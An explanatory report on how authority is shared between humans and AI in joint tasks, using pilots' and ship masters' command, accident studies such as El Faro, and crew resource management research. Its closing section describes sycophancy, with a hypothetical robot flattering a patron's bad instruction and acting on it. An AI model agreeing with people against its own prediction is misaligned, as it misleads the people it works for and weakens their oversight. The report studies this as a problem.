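# Sharing authority between humans and AI in joint tasks: strict hierarchy, delegated domains and equal initiative

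## What authority is and three ways to share it

People and machines that work on a task together need a way to settle who decides what. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that others in the team must act on. Aircraft crews, ship crews and sports teams have long shared authority by rule or habit, and engineers have faced the question of how to share it with computers for decades. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) begins its history of the question in 1951, when a committee of the US National Research Council listed what people and machines each do better, as a first step toward designing an air traffic control system. AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, not only by giving answers) make the question harder because they can start things that nobody asked for.

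*A Hierarchical Framework for Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Crowley, Coutaz and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical household robot as its running example. The robot's owner, called its patron, has authority over it and gives it certain jobs, such as cleaning or cooking. The patron might ask it to watch a sauce on the stove and make sure it does not burn. The paper also mentions an alternative in which the robot could have authority to start tasks unasked, either to help the patron or to avoid an "undesirable situation". The paper does not name the situation, but suppose it is a fire, with the patron out of the kitchen and a dishcloth lying against the burner.

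### Authority, initiative, responsibility and override

By asking the robot to watch the sauce, the patron gives it a domain, a bounded set of tasks over which one member has authority. If the robot decides to lower the heat, a guest who prefers a fast boil has to accept that. The robot may be able to cook a different dinner and still have no right to do so. Some recent schemes for AI agents also separate ability from permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, rates the two separately and caps permission at each level of ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, relays the practical consequence that evaluators should measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user, in addition to testing its capability.

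Moving the dishcloth isn't part of making the sauce, so whether the robot may do it is a question about initiative, the freedom to start a task or propose a change without waiting for an instruction. Crowley and colleagues treat initiative as another kind of authority, as does *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), which has separate entries for the authority to carry out a task, to break it into sub-tasks, to start new tasks without an outside trigger, and to rearrange the collaboration itself. A separate word is still useful because a robot can have initiative without much authority over a task, or the reverse. For example, it may be free to call the patron back to the kitchen but not to touch the cloth. Or it may have full authority over every sauce it cooks but never start one until somebody asks.

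If the sauce burns anyway, the guests will blame the patron. Responsibility is the duty to answer for an outcome, and someone who hands over a task may keep that duty. Crowley and colleagues write of the patron delegating "responsibility" for the cooking, which is how people normally talk, but it confuses responsibility with authority. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) examines the case where one agent has authority to perform an activity and a different agent is responsible for the result. The paper defines authority more narrowly, as the requirement to execute a task, but the argument still applies. The responsible agent has to get information about the work, monitor whoever is doing it and perhaps step in, and a plan that lists only who does what leaves out these extra tasks.

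To see how much extra work this makes, Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft descending into Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They tested all 25 combinations of five ways to allocate authority and five ways to allocate responsibility, ranging from everything with the controller to everything with the flight crews. The total load on each agent, tasks plus monitoring, depended more on who held responsibility than on who held authority. However, the software generated a monitoring action every time authority and responsibility were held by different agents, and the simulated crews and controller never made a mistake or ran late. The simulation therefore gives an idea of how much work real controllers would have if they monitored what they answer for, but it cannot show that they do. Similarly, handing over the sauce saves the patron less effort than it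 seems to, because someone who has to answer for the dinner must keep checking the stove.

An override is an act that stops, reverses or replaces another member's decision or action. For example, the patron comes back, finds that the robot has turned the heat down, and turns it up again. Authority is a standing right, whereas an override is an event that can happen without any right, as when a guest secretly turns the burner up. Someone can also have every right to override but fail to do it because they are upstairs or notice the smoke too late. The robot can override the patron too, for example by turning off a burner the patron has just lit.

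### The three arrangements

Crowley and colleagues distinguish three ways of sharing authority. In a strict hierarchy, one member can overrule the other, as in an aircraft or maritime crew. In what this report calls delegated domain control, each member has primary authority over some kinds of task and can accept authority over other kinds by an agreed procedure. They say this is common but give no example. With equal initiative, every member can start tasks based on its own understanding of the common goals and the current situation. They think this can happen in some team sports, such as football or ice hockey.

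The three arrangements handle disagreement differently. Suppose the patron wants the sauce at a rolling boil and the robot predicts that it will burn. In a strict hierarchy with the patron on top, the robot can object, but the heat goes up. With delegated domains, the heat stays down as long as the sauce is the robot's responsibility, and the patron has to take the sauce back before turning it up. Under equal initiative, either of them may turn the knob, so each can undo what the other did. Crowley and colleagues specify who may start but give no rule for whose setting stays. Such a team presumably avoids fighting over the knob because its members see the same situation and want the same thing. Crowley and colleagues do remark that a shared understanding of the situation, the goal and the plan makes this kind of collaboration easier, though they say it of all three arrangements.

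They place authority at what they call the operational level, the third of five levels of collaboration, each of which builds on the ones below it. The first is reactive collaboration, which runs at the speed of reflexes, 80 to 300 milliseconds in people, as when the robot steers through a crowd of pedestrians. The second, situational collaboration, depends on a shared awareness of what is around and what it means. At the operational level the partners plan and carry out tasks, so they have to share goals, sub-goals, tasks and plans of action. The top two levels are the exchange of know-how and joint creative work. Putting authority in the middle seems right. Two people dodging each other on a pavement have no time to settle who decides, but two people planning dinner do, and their plans can easily be incompatible.

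The classification is a useful vocabulary, but it is not a tested theory. It takes up one short paragraph in a survey of research problems. Crowley and colleagues ran no experiment on it and cite no study that compares the arrangements, so any case for preferring one arrangement to another has to come from other sources. They do not claim that the list is complete, and a jury, which decides by vote, does not fit comfortably into any of the three.

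### How the arrangements differ from scales of automation

Engineers have mostly described the division of work between people and computers with a scale that runs from manual to fully automatic. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version that Cummings reprints, the computer offers no assistance at level 1 and suggests one course of action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting, at level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring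 information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can therefore gather data with little human help but leave most of the choice of action to a person.

Such a scale measures how much the machine does, while the three arrangements concern whose decision stands when the members disagree. The two partly overlap, because approval at level 5 and a veto at level 6 both give the human the final decision, and Cummings notes that the scale addresses who has authority to make it. But the amount of work a machine does and its authority can vary separately. An autopilot may fly nearly all of a long route without taking over any of the captain's command. A microwave oven makes almost no decisions, yet it will not run with the door open, whatever the cook wants. At level 7, the robot turns the heat down and then reports it, but the scale does not specify whether the patron may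 turn it up again.

A single level of automation for a whole machine also hides differences between its functions and changes over time. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on AI in military teams, treats the level as something that can differ between functions, and both the level and the distribution of authority as things that can change over time. On an ordinary flight, an airline pilot may steer the course during the climb while automation manages the altitude. The pilots often hand both to automation in the cruise, and may take one back in the descent. Critics cited in the report object that scales of automation lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that levels can and do shift during the work, and that designers have to make these choices with or without a scale. The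 defenders seem right, at least, that the division need not be fixed. A pair can also work as a hierarchy on one function and by domains on another, and change both arrangements partway through the job.

Newer scales for AI agents come closer to describing authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take control of the agent's work at any point, while an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. These descriptions specify who may stop whom, which the 1978 scale mostly did not. The middle of the new scale is less clear. At the consultant level, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes it, the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences. A designer still has to decide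 what happens when the user's preference conflicts with the agent's plan.

### Mixed arrangements in real teams

The teams that Crowley and colleagues use as examples mix the three ways of sharing authority more than the examples suggest. In an airliner, the captain commands and can take control of the aircraft at any time, but the first officer also has duties. One pilot, the pilot flying, controls the aircraft, while the other, the pilot monitoring, checks and supports. Either may be the captain, so the first officer can be flying while the captain monitors, which is a delegated domain inside a hierarchy. Either pilot may also call out a danger without waiting for permission, which is equal initiative over one kind of act. Football is mixed too, since the players improvise, but the goalkeeper has a domain and the coach decides who is on the pitch.

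People under orders can take initiative without undermining the hierarchy. The National Academies committee cites studies of military tactical teams in training, in which the most successful teams communicated clearly and also noticed and started additional tasks as the need arose. These observations can't establish that initiative made the teams successful.

A National Academies committee lists three possible roles for AI in a team with people: a helper under human supervision, an equal teammate, or a limiter on what the human does. The committee says that calling a person and an AI system a team does not make them equal in authority. It holds that the human should generally have authority over the AI, because people are legally and morally accountable for their actions and work better when they stay engaged. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also wants the human in charge, but he would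 replace the word "teammate" with "supertool" or "active appliance" to make human control clearer. In reply, the committee keeps the word because it wants designers to think about coordination and mutual support.

A household robot would probably use a mixture as well. The patron could overrule it on anything, the robot would be in charge of the sauce until the patron took over, and it could pull a dishcloth away from a flame without asking. If the patron calls from the next room to leave the cloth alone, the robot has standing permission to act but a direct order not to, so the household needs a rule for which takes priority. In aircraft and ship crews, the commander has the final say.

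## How strict hierarchy works in aircraft and ship crews

### The legal basis of command

The US federal rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3, published online in the eCFR) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and gives them final authority over it. If an in-flight emergency, such as smoke in the cabin, requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in the same part of the code as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards.

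The legal definition of a pilot in command, which the US pilots' association AOPA quotes in *Who's the boss*, requires that the person be designated before or during the flight. That person therefore holds command even when someone else is at the controls.

At sea, the law protects the master (the ship's captain) mainly by restraining everyone else. Under regulation 34-1 in chapter V of SOLAS, the international convention on safety of life at sea, no one, including the owner, charterer and operating company, may prevent or restrict a decision that the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. *MGN 610*, guidance from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), reprints the regulation. Clause 5.2 of the *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993), from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, requires each company to establish in its safety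 management system that the master has "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and pollution.

This authority covers only safety and pollution, so it gives a master no special say over freight rates. When the transport department first wrote the SOLAS rule into UK law, in *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, it left intact the powers of harbour masters and pilots (local navigators who guide ships). A master may also be afraid to use the authority. The Maritime Executive's *Who's Really in Charge of the Ship?* mentions fear of dismissal, reprimand or a lost promotion, and advises masters to document their reasons because they may have to defend the decision in court.

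### One cycle of command

Suppose a ship is approaching a turn. The master already has a voyage plan, which SOLAS requires and port inspectors can check. At the turning point the master orders "starboard ten", meaning ten degrees of rudder to the right. The helmsman repeats the order, turns the wheel and reports that it is at starboard ten. The master checks the rudder indicator and then the bow. If the bow swings too slowly, the master orders more rudder. If the helmsman has turned the wheel the wrong way, the master corrects the helmsman or puts someone else on the wheel.

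Having the helmsman repeat an order exposes a mishearing, but not a mistake in the order itself. Watching the result can expose that mistake too, provided its effects appear early enough to fix. The ISM Code makes the master responsible for giving clear and simple orders and for verifying that the crew observes the requirements.

A pilot who takes over the controls must announce "I have control", as Becker and Ayton explain in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (2024). Without the announcement, both pilots may steer at once, and on most aircraft with electronic side sticks they can push the sticks in opposite directions.

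Crews often fail at monitoring. ACT ARC's *Recommendation 16-4*, from a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on airline training, cites a long list of accidents and incidents in which poor monitoring played a part. Its main examples are the crashes of Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214. In every case on the list, the crew failed to notice and respond to a critical event affecting the flight path. The committee partly blames airlines' inadequate monitoring procedures and training.

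### Command without the controls

The captain of an airliner usually decides who is the pilot flying and who is the pilot monitoring, and the two pilots customarily swap roles after each flight. The pilot flying may use the autopilot instead of steering by hand. The pilot monitoring watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot. The captain stays in command in either role.

Airlines used to call the pilot who monitors the flight the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), a circular on standard procedures, adopted "pilot monitoring" instead because research, accident data and pilots' experience pointed to the importance of monitoring. 50skyshades' *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* reports that the FAA later found that operators' manuals did not always define the two roles clearly. The FAA advised a pilot who has to do something distracting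 to swap roles with the other pilot.

Ships separate command from control even further than aircraft do. An officer of the watch navigates and a helmsman may steer, but the master remains in command even while asleep.

### More accidents with the captain flying

If it made no difference which pilot flew, captains and first officers would have accidents in proportion to the flights each flew. Becker and Ayton tested this on airline accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020, using a database from the Jet Airliner Crash Data Evaluation Centre in Hamburg. They excluded military and small aircraft, events involving more than one aircraft, most events on the ground and events with purely technical causes. They could work out who was flying in 841 of the remaining 2,293 events, and 5,318 people died in those 841.

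| | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond repair | 163 | 41 | 79.9% |
| Serious incidents | 394 | 184 | 68.2% |
| Incidents | 40 | 19 | 67.8% |
| All events | 597 | 244 | 71.0% |
| Deaths | 4,079 | 1,239 | 76.7% |

Captains were flying in almost two and a half times as many events as first officers were, a difference too large to be chance if the two fly equally often (p < 0.001). The captain's share was above 65% in every region and rose over the two decades, even though airlines trained their crews in teamwork.

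Becker and Ayton's test counts each death separately, so it treats the passengers on one aircraft as independent evidence, even though the deaths came from only 90 events. The average fatal event killed 57 people when the captain was flying and 69 when the first officer was, a difference that could easily be chance. More people died in total with captains flying because captains were flying in 72 of the 90 fatal events.

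All these comparisons assume that captains fly about half of all flights. Becker and Ayton base this on the custom of captains and first officers taking turns at the controls, and they checked it with bird and wildlife strikes, which should not depend on who is flying. In the 30 strikes where they could identify the pilot flying, it was the captain in 14 and the first officer in 16. That fits an even split, but so small a sample is also compatible with captains flying anywhere from about 30% to 65% of flights. At 65%, a flight with the captain at the controls would be only about 1.3 times as likely to end in one of these events as a flight with the first officer at the controls, instead of 2.4 times.

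Takeovers inflate the captain's count too. Becker and Ayton counted the captain as flying if a first officer bounced a landing and the captain then took the controls and crashed, and also in the 55 events where both pilots were on the controls at once. When they reassigned all 107 such events to the first officer, captains were still counted as flying in 490 events and first officers in 351, a ratio of about 1.4 to one. Takeovers could therefore explain a large part of the gap, but some of it would remain unless captains also fly well over half of all flights.

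Captains might also keep the harder flights for themselves. Some regulators and airlines require the captain to fly in very low visibility or into certain airports, such as Aspen and Funchal. Becker and Ayton reply that these requirements are rare and that the first officer usually flies the next leg. But swapping legs only equalises the number of flights, and one leg may be much harder than the other. The bird strikes don't rule out this explanation either. Captains were flying in 70% of the events in which the aircraft had no technical fault or emergency, but that group includes flights in bad weather and over difficult terrain.

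Becker and Ayton also judged whether the crew could have prevented each event. Among the aircraft losses they considered preventable, captains were flying in 149 and first officers in 30. Among those they considered unpreventable, captains were flying in 9 and first officers in 10, as one would expect if having the captain fly caused the difference in preventable losses. However, across unpreventable events of every severity, captains were flying in 45 of 71, or 63%. That share should be close to half if neither pilot could have changed the outcome. Perhaps captains had taken over after something broke, or perhaps they fly more than half of all flights, or riskier ones.

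A simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais, summarised by Becker and Ayton, provides better evidence against the harder-flights explanation. Sixty-two airline pilots faced the same approach, with a tailwind that called for breaking off the landing. Only about half did so. Captains and first officers made similar decisions when they were flying, but when they were monitoring, captains broke off the landing significantly more often. Captains therefore seem to be better safeguards than first officers in the monitoring role.

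Most older accident studies also suggest a disadvantage when the captain flies. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain was flying in 30 of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990, but it drew no conclusion from this. A later review of 50 US accidents found no effect. The evidence supports a real disadvantage, but the true ratio is probably well below 2.4.

Three explanations are common, and they may all be partly right. A captain who is flying has less attention left for decisions. First officers have less experience, so they are more likely to lose track of the situation while monitoring. They may also hesitate to correct someone who outranks them. The accident data can't separate these causes, but each is a reason to have the captain monitor.

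Researchers have advised captains for decades to let the first officer fly when the workload rises, but captains tend to take the controls themselves. In 52 of the 55 events with an announced change of control, the captain took over from the first officer. Captains may feel obliged to fly because they answer for the flight. At least one large European airline agreed with the researchers and had the first officer fly from the start of the descent until the crew had to decide whether to land. If captains monitored on every flight, however, their own flying skills could fade. Becker and Ayton suggest training both pilots for command, so that they could alternate both command and the controls, with the commander always monitoring while the other pilot flies.

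### A human commander and an AI subordinate

When the subordinate is an AI, the command cycle can run in two ways. The AI can propose an action and wait for the human to approve it, or it can act while the human monitors it and steps in when necessary, much as a captain monitors a first officer.

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of both arrangements in a disaster-response game on a university campus in Nottingham. Players with smartphones acted as rescue workers who had to carry targets to safety before an imaginary radioactive cloud arrived. Each target needed two players with particular roles; fuel, for example, needed a soldier and a transporter. Only the coordinators at headquarters could see the whole cloud. A planning agent, an optimisation program much simpler than today's AI agents, decided who should team up and where they should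 go.

In the monitoring version, the agent sent its instructions straight to the players, and the coordinators could only watch and send text messages. The players accepted 24 of the agent's 51 instructions and completed 21. They often refused to leave a partner or drop a task halfway through. The coordinators' role was to supervise the agent, but they had no reliable way to override it. They sent 16 task orders, some of which contradicted the agent's, and the players carried out five. The coordinators said afterwards that they felt they had been supporting the agent rather than taking control.

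Fischer and colleagues then rebuilt the system so that a coordinator had to approve each assignment before it reached the players. The coordinators passed 34 of the agent's 45 proposals unchanged, altered or dropped the rest, and added five assignments of their own. Of the 39 assignments sent, the players accepted 30 (77%, up from 47%) and completed 28 (72%, up from about 42%). Human approval seems to have reduced wasted orders, but the teams rescued about 70% of the targets in both versions. This comparison is uncertain because each version ran for only two games with different players, and the second also had a better interface.

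The agent once proposed a new target for two players who were already walking towards their old one. It treated them as free because they had not both pressed "accept". The human coordinator worked out what had happened, marked the old task to keep and asked for a new plan. Helmsmen prevent this kind of confusion by repeating orders. In an earlier version of the game without an agent, players did not answer most of headquarters' messages, and coordinators had to infer from movements on a map whether anyone was obeying. Even in the final version, eight of the 39 orders got no full reply.

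European aviation researchers have since built prototypes in which the human officially stays in charge. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes three of them. COMBI helps a two-pilot crew when bad weather closes both the destination and the backup airport. Finding another airport by hand can take 12 to 15 minutes, because the crew has to consider fuel, runways, ground services and passengers' onward journeys. COMBI finds up to three options in under a minute. The pilots can question its selection before they choose, so this is the approval form of hierarchy, and they have enough time to judge the options properly.

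FOCUS helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock, such as a lightning strike, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. Sensors track the pilot's breathing, heart rate, skin and gaze. If the pilot is looking in the wrong place, FOCUS highlights the instrument that matters. The pilot remains in charge and can switch the help off once back in control. In two simulator studies, pilots using FOCUS quickly regained their understanding of the situation. During those 20 seconds, however, FOCUS directs the pilot's attention, though it is subordinate to the pilot, who is in no condition to judge whether it is right.

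The third prototype works in an airport control tower, where it suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the prototype puts the new order into effect. This is level 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, where the human has a limited time to veto. The controller has the final say only if they notice the change, understand it and react in time.

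Becker and Ayton's results only weakly support letting the AI act while the human monitors, because an AI differs from a first officer. A captain knows how to judge a first officer's flying, having done the same job for years and perhaps flown the previous leg. But a pilot may be unable to follow an AI's calculations unless its designers add an explanation, according to the EUROCONTROL paper. A human who monitors an AI on every flight would also lose the practice that captains get from swapping roles.

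### The commander as bottleneck and source of error

A strict hierarchy can act only as fast as its commander can decide. The Nottingham agent produced about 22 proposals in each half-hour game. Even at that rate, Fischer and colleagues saw coordinators approve some plans quickly and without discussion, including plans that split up teams for no good reason. They attribute this to complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right. More careful checks would help only until they took up all of the coordinators' time. The problem is worse with an AI that proposes something every second, because either the AI waits for the human or the human approves proposals without really looking at them.

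The team also suffers from the commander's mistakes. At the start of one Nottingham game, a coordinator called the agent's plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four assignments with targets close to the radioactive cloud, reasoning that the team should fetch the distant ones first. The players completed only one of the three. Headquarters had to cancel two assignments, and two players "died" in the cloud. The agent did not warn the coordinator about these changes, and Fischer and colleagues suggest that a future version could comment on a human's edits or simulate their effects. Ship's officers can already warn their commander, but a warning may not be enough. In 2015, the master of the cargo ship El Faro held a course towards a hurricane despite his officers' concerns.

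## How subordinates warn and challenge a commander

A commander who is asleep, busy or mistaken needs bad news from subordinates, who often soften it or keep it to themselves. One cause is the authority gradient, a gap in rank, experience or confidence that makes a junior member of a team slow to object. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, trace the term to aviation research from 1992 and point out that the gap can also lead a senior member to overestimate what a junior member knows and leave something important out of an order.

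### The loss of El Faro

El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on the evening of 29 September 2015 with 33 people on board. *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident, reconstructs the voyage from a recorder retrieved from the seabed. Tropical Storm Joaquin was growing near the Bahamas, and the master planned to pass south of it. By the next morning the storm was a hurricane, moving south-west. The master shifted the route slightly south twice that day. When a helmsman asked whether they might turn round, he answered, "No, no, no."

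The master left the bridge at about 8 p.m., after telling the third mate, the officer on watch, to call if he saw anything he didn't like. The third mate soon told the helmsman that television forecasts showed a stronger storm than the ship's weather program did, but added, "Maybe I'm just being a Chicken Little."

At 10:53 p.m. the ship received an advisory that put the winds at 100 knots. The third mate phoned the master at 11:05 and said that the storm was moving towards their route and they would meet it at about 4 a.m. He suggested that the master look at the forecast "if you have a chance". He gave the wind speed as 100 miles per hour, although 100 knots is 115 miles per hour. Eight minutes later he called again with better numbers. He said the ship would be 22 miles from the storm's centre at 4 a.m., but "at 0200 we could head south and that would open it up some".

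The recorder did not capture the master's end of these calls, so the only record of his answers is what the officers repeated. According to the third mate, the master thought they would be south of the storm by then and the wind would not be a problem. The third mate told the helmsman that he trusted this, but that being 20 miles from such winds "doesn't even sound right".

The second mate took over the watch at about midnight and worked out a route south through a gap in the islands. At 1:20 a.m. she woke the master by phone, told him that "it isn't lookin' good right now" and suggested turning straight south at 2 a.m. According to Professional Mariner's *I think we just lost the plant*, she told the helmsman afterwards, "He said to run it," meaning the course already planned. She then turned the ship onto the next leg of that course, which led towards the hurricane.

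The master returned to the bridge at 4:09 a.m. and said he had slept "like a baby". The wind was already heeling the ship over. Water got into a cargo hold through an open hatch, and the engine lost oil pressure and stopped. The second mate sent distress messages at 7:13, and the ship sank about half an hour later, killing everyone aboard.

The NTSB put most of the blame on the master, naming as the probable cause his insufficient action to avoid the hurricane, his use of old weather information and his late decision to muster the crew. He received files for his weather program by email. The file available when the third mate called him matched an advisory that the bridge had received six hours earlier, so opening it in his cabin might not have changed his mind. He did not go to the bridge, which had the current advisory.

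The investigators also criticised the two officers, though more gently. They described the officers' calls as hints and preferences, and concluded that a more assertive warning might have improved the master's situation awareness (his grasp of what was happening and what would happen next). The officers had reasons to defer to him. They admired his experience of storms off Alaska, crews traditionally treat a master's authority as absolute, and an officer who defies the master risks punishment for insubordination.

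The criticism seems harsh when applied to the third mate's second call, which gave a distance, a wind speed, a time and a manoeuvre. The master had asked for such calls. The NTSB itself concluded that suggestions from two officers should have made the master at least review the weather, and that he should have returned to the bridge.

### Errors that nobody challenged

The NTSB had looked for a pattern in such failures two decades earlier. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that the NTSB had found the crew's actions caused or contributed to. It identifies 302 errors, including 70 failures to notice or challenge somebody else's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). First officers made 54 of these 70 failures. In 53 of the 70, the error that went unnoticed or unchallenged was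 one the NTSB considered a cause of the accident.

Crews leave some kinds of error unchallenged much more often than others. The last column of this table gives the share of each kind that went unchallenged.

| Kind of error | Errors made | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situation awareness, such as flying to a wrong altitude | 19 | 13 | 68% |
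| Procedures, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Communication | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| All others | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| Total | 232 | 70 | 30% |

These shares are minimums. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator about the same study, explains that colleagues challenged some of the remaining errors, but for others there was too little evidence to count a failure to challenge. The reviewers also counted only one failure when a colleague stayed silent about several similar errors.

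Even so, the difference between decision errors and procedural errors is large, and the NTSB offers a plausible explanation. A captain has little to argue about when a first officer points out that the captain forgot to switch on a transponder, but telling a captain to abandon a landing questions the captain's judgement. It is also hard to know when to challenge a failure to act, and 20 of the 28 unchallenged decision errors were of this kind. A captain who should break off an approach has many seconds in which to do it, so the first officer may keep waiting. The first officer may also have agreed with the decision. The reviewers could not tell whether a pilot who kept quiet had noticed the error.

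The 84% figure comes from a sample of accidents, so it can't show how often challenges fail. When a first officer speaks up and the captain corrects the error, there is usually no accident and the flight isn't counted. Observations of ordinary flights give a better estimate of how often crews notice errors. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, report audits of over 2,000 airline flights, in which crews failed to detect 64% of their unintentional errors. Many errors therefore go unchallenged because nobody notices them, rather than because someone is afraid to speak up.

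Silence is also less common in accidents than the gradient would suggest. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit recordings from 172 accidents and found that somebody in the crew had raised a safety concern in all but two. This is consistent with the NTSB's count, because a crew member may mention the weather but miss the altitude, or speak up too late. Getting juniors to speak up is therefore not enough. Someone also has to listen, which is what most clearly failed to happen on El Faro.

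### Which wording works

Ute Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a report for NASA, tested how pilots correct each other. In her first study, 157 pilots from three large US airlines read eight short descriptions of a colleague's error and wrote down exactly what they would say. In one of them, the other pilot is flying towards thunderstorms. Fischer sorted the requests by how directly they asked for action:

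- Command: "Turn 30° right."
- Crew obligation statement: "I think we need to deviate right about now."
- Crew suggestion: "Let's go around the weather."
- Query: "Which direction would you like to deviate?"
- Preference: "I think it would be wise to turn left or right."
- Hint: "That return at 25 miles looks mean," referring to an echo on the weather radar.

Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers most often hinted. Both became more direct when the danger was greater, though first officers still hinted most often. First officers became less direct when an error was both dangerous and embarrassing for the captain. A study of 376 pilots from three European countries found the same pattern with a smaller gap between the ranks, and in one group first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. A comparison with 28 female US pilots found that wording varied with rank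 but mostly not with gender.

Fischer then asked 63 pilots to rate how well different wordings would work. Captains imagined hearing the statements from a first officer, and first officers imagined hearing them from a captain. Both groups rated commands as less effective than crew obligation statements, even in dangerous situations. Adding the reason for a request raised its rating without making it seem less direct. On this evidence, a good challenge would be "We need to turn right now, because there's a storm 25 miles ahead." Here the first officer says what to do and why, and presents the problem as the crew's rather than the captain's.

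The El Faro report cites related work by Fischer and a colleague in support of both commands and crew obligation statements, and says that hints were unlikely to change a senior pilot's mind. Fischer's ratings support only the crew obligation statements. Pilots rated commands lower, and they also rated hints highly. But pilots who rate sentences on paper know that each one is a correction, whereas a tired captain may hear a hint as small talk. The ratings record only what pilots think would persuade them, so they can't show what would have persuaded the master of El Faro, who had already heard a reason and a suggested action from the third mate.

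### Crew resource management

Airlines' main remedy for steep authority gradients is crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. It grew out of accidents in the 1970s. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, partly because the copilot and flight engineer did not challenge their captain's decision to take off. In 1978 a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel in Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing gear problem. The NTSB concluded that the copilot and flight engineer had failed either to grasp how little fuel remained or to get their concern across to the captain.

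The training commonly includes a ladder of challenges. A first officer who sees the captain descending too low might begin with a hint or question about the altitude. If nothing changes, the first officer states the problem explicitly and says what to do about it. If the captain still doesn't respond and the ground is close, the first officer takes control of the aircraft. The ladder gives a junior pilot a way to become more forceful without inventing one in a crisis, and the captain has learned to expect it.

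Airlines also made one kind of challenge binding. Under the "no fault" go-around rule described in the El Faro report, a captain must break off a landing if the first officer asks, without question or penalty. The captain keeps command, and the two can argue about the decision once they are safely climbing.

Ships have a version of the training, called bridge resource management, but El Faro's crew got little benefit from it. The master had last taken a course in 2003 and the other deck officers in 2013. The company required quarterly training on board, but investigators found no evidence of it, and the August 2015 edition of the company's training manual had dropped the section on bridge resource management. Even with training, the top step of the ladder would have been hard to use, because a mate who turned the ship south against orders would have been defying the master over a forecast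 that might have turned out wrong.

The evidence that the training changes behaviour is mixed. Noort and colleagues found that both speaking up and listening changed over the decades, but only in settings with low power distance, where people are less willing to accept unequal power as normal. They infer from this that the training partly works. Much else in aviation changed over the same period, however, so the training may not explain the whole effect. Sumwalt and colleagues say that the courses have generally made crews better at challenging one another, but they offer no measurements to support this.

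Attitudes are easier to change than habits, but according to the regulator's guidance, quoted in the NTSB letter, improvements tend to disappear without repeated training. In a dissertation using data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a US airline, Perkins finds that more advanced training in interpersonal skills reduces self-silencing, which suggests that the standard courses leave some of the problem in place.

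Training commanders to listen may matter as much as training juniors to speak up. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* examined cockpit conversations before incidents and found that effective listeners either acted on a concern or worked through what it meant with the person who raised it. This repaired the crew's shared understanding of the situation and helped to avert accidents. As far as the officers' side of the calls shows, the master of El Faro did neither and answered from his existing understanding of the situation.

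### When the subordinate is an AI

An AI agent does not risk its job by objecting, but it may stay silent for other reasons. The planning agent in the Nottingham game, for example, had no function for commenting on a coordinator's changes, so it could not have objected even to a crew trained to welcome objections.

Training may push language models towards agreeing with people. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. If people give higher scores to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree even when they are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Tomašev and colleagues argue that sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions may make an agent reluctant to challenge, change or reject a request from a human or another AI.

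Suppose the patron tells the household robot to boil the sauce hard for another hour. The robot's model predicts that the sauce will burn, but the robot calls the instruction a good idea and turns up the heat. A patron following crew resource management would tell the robot that objections are welcome. That removes one of a junior officer's reasons for silence, but a sycophantic robot might then object to good instructions as readily as to bad ones, because it expects objections to please the patron.

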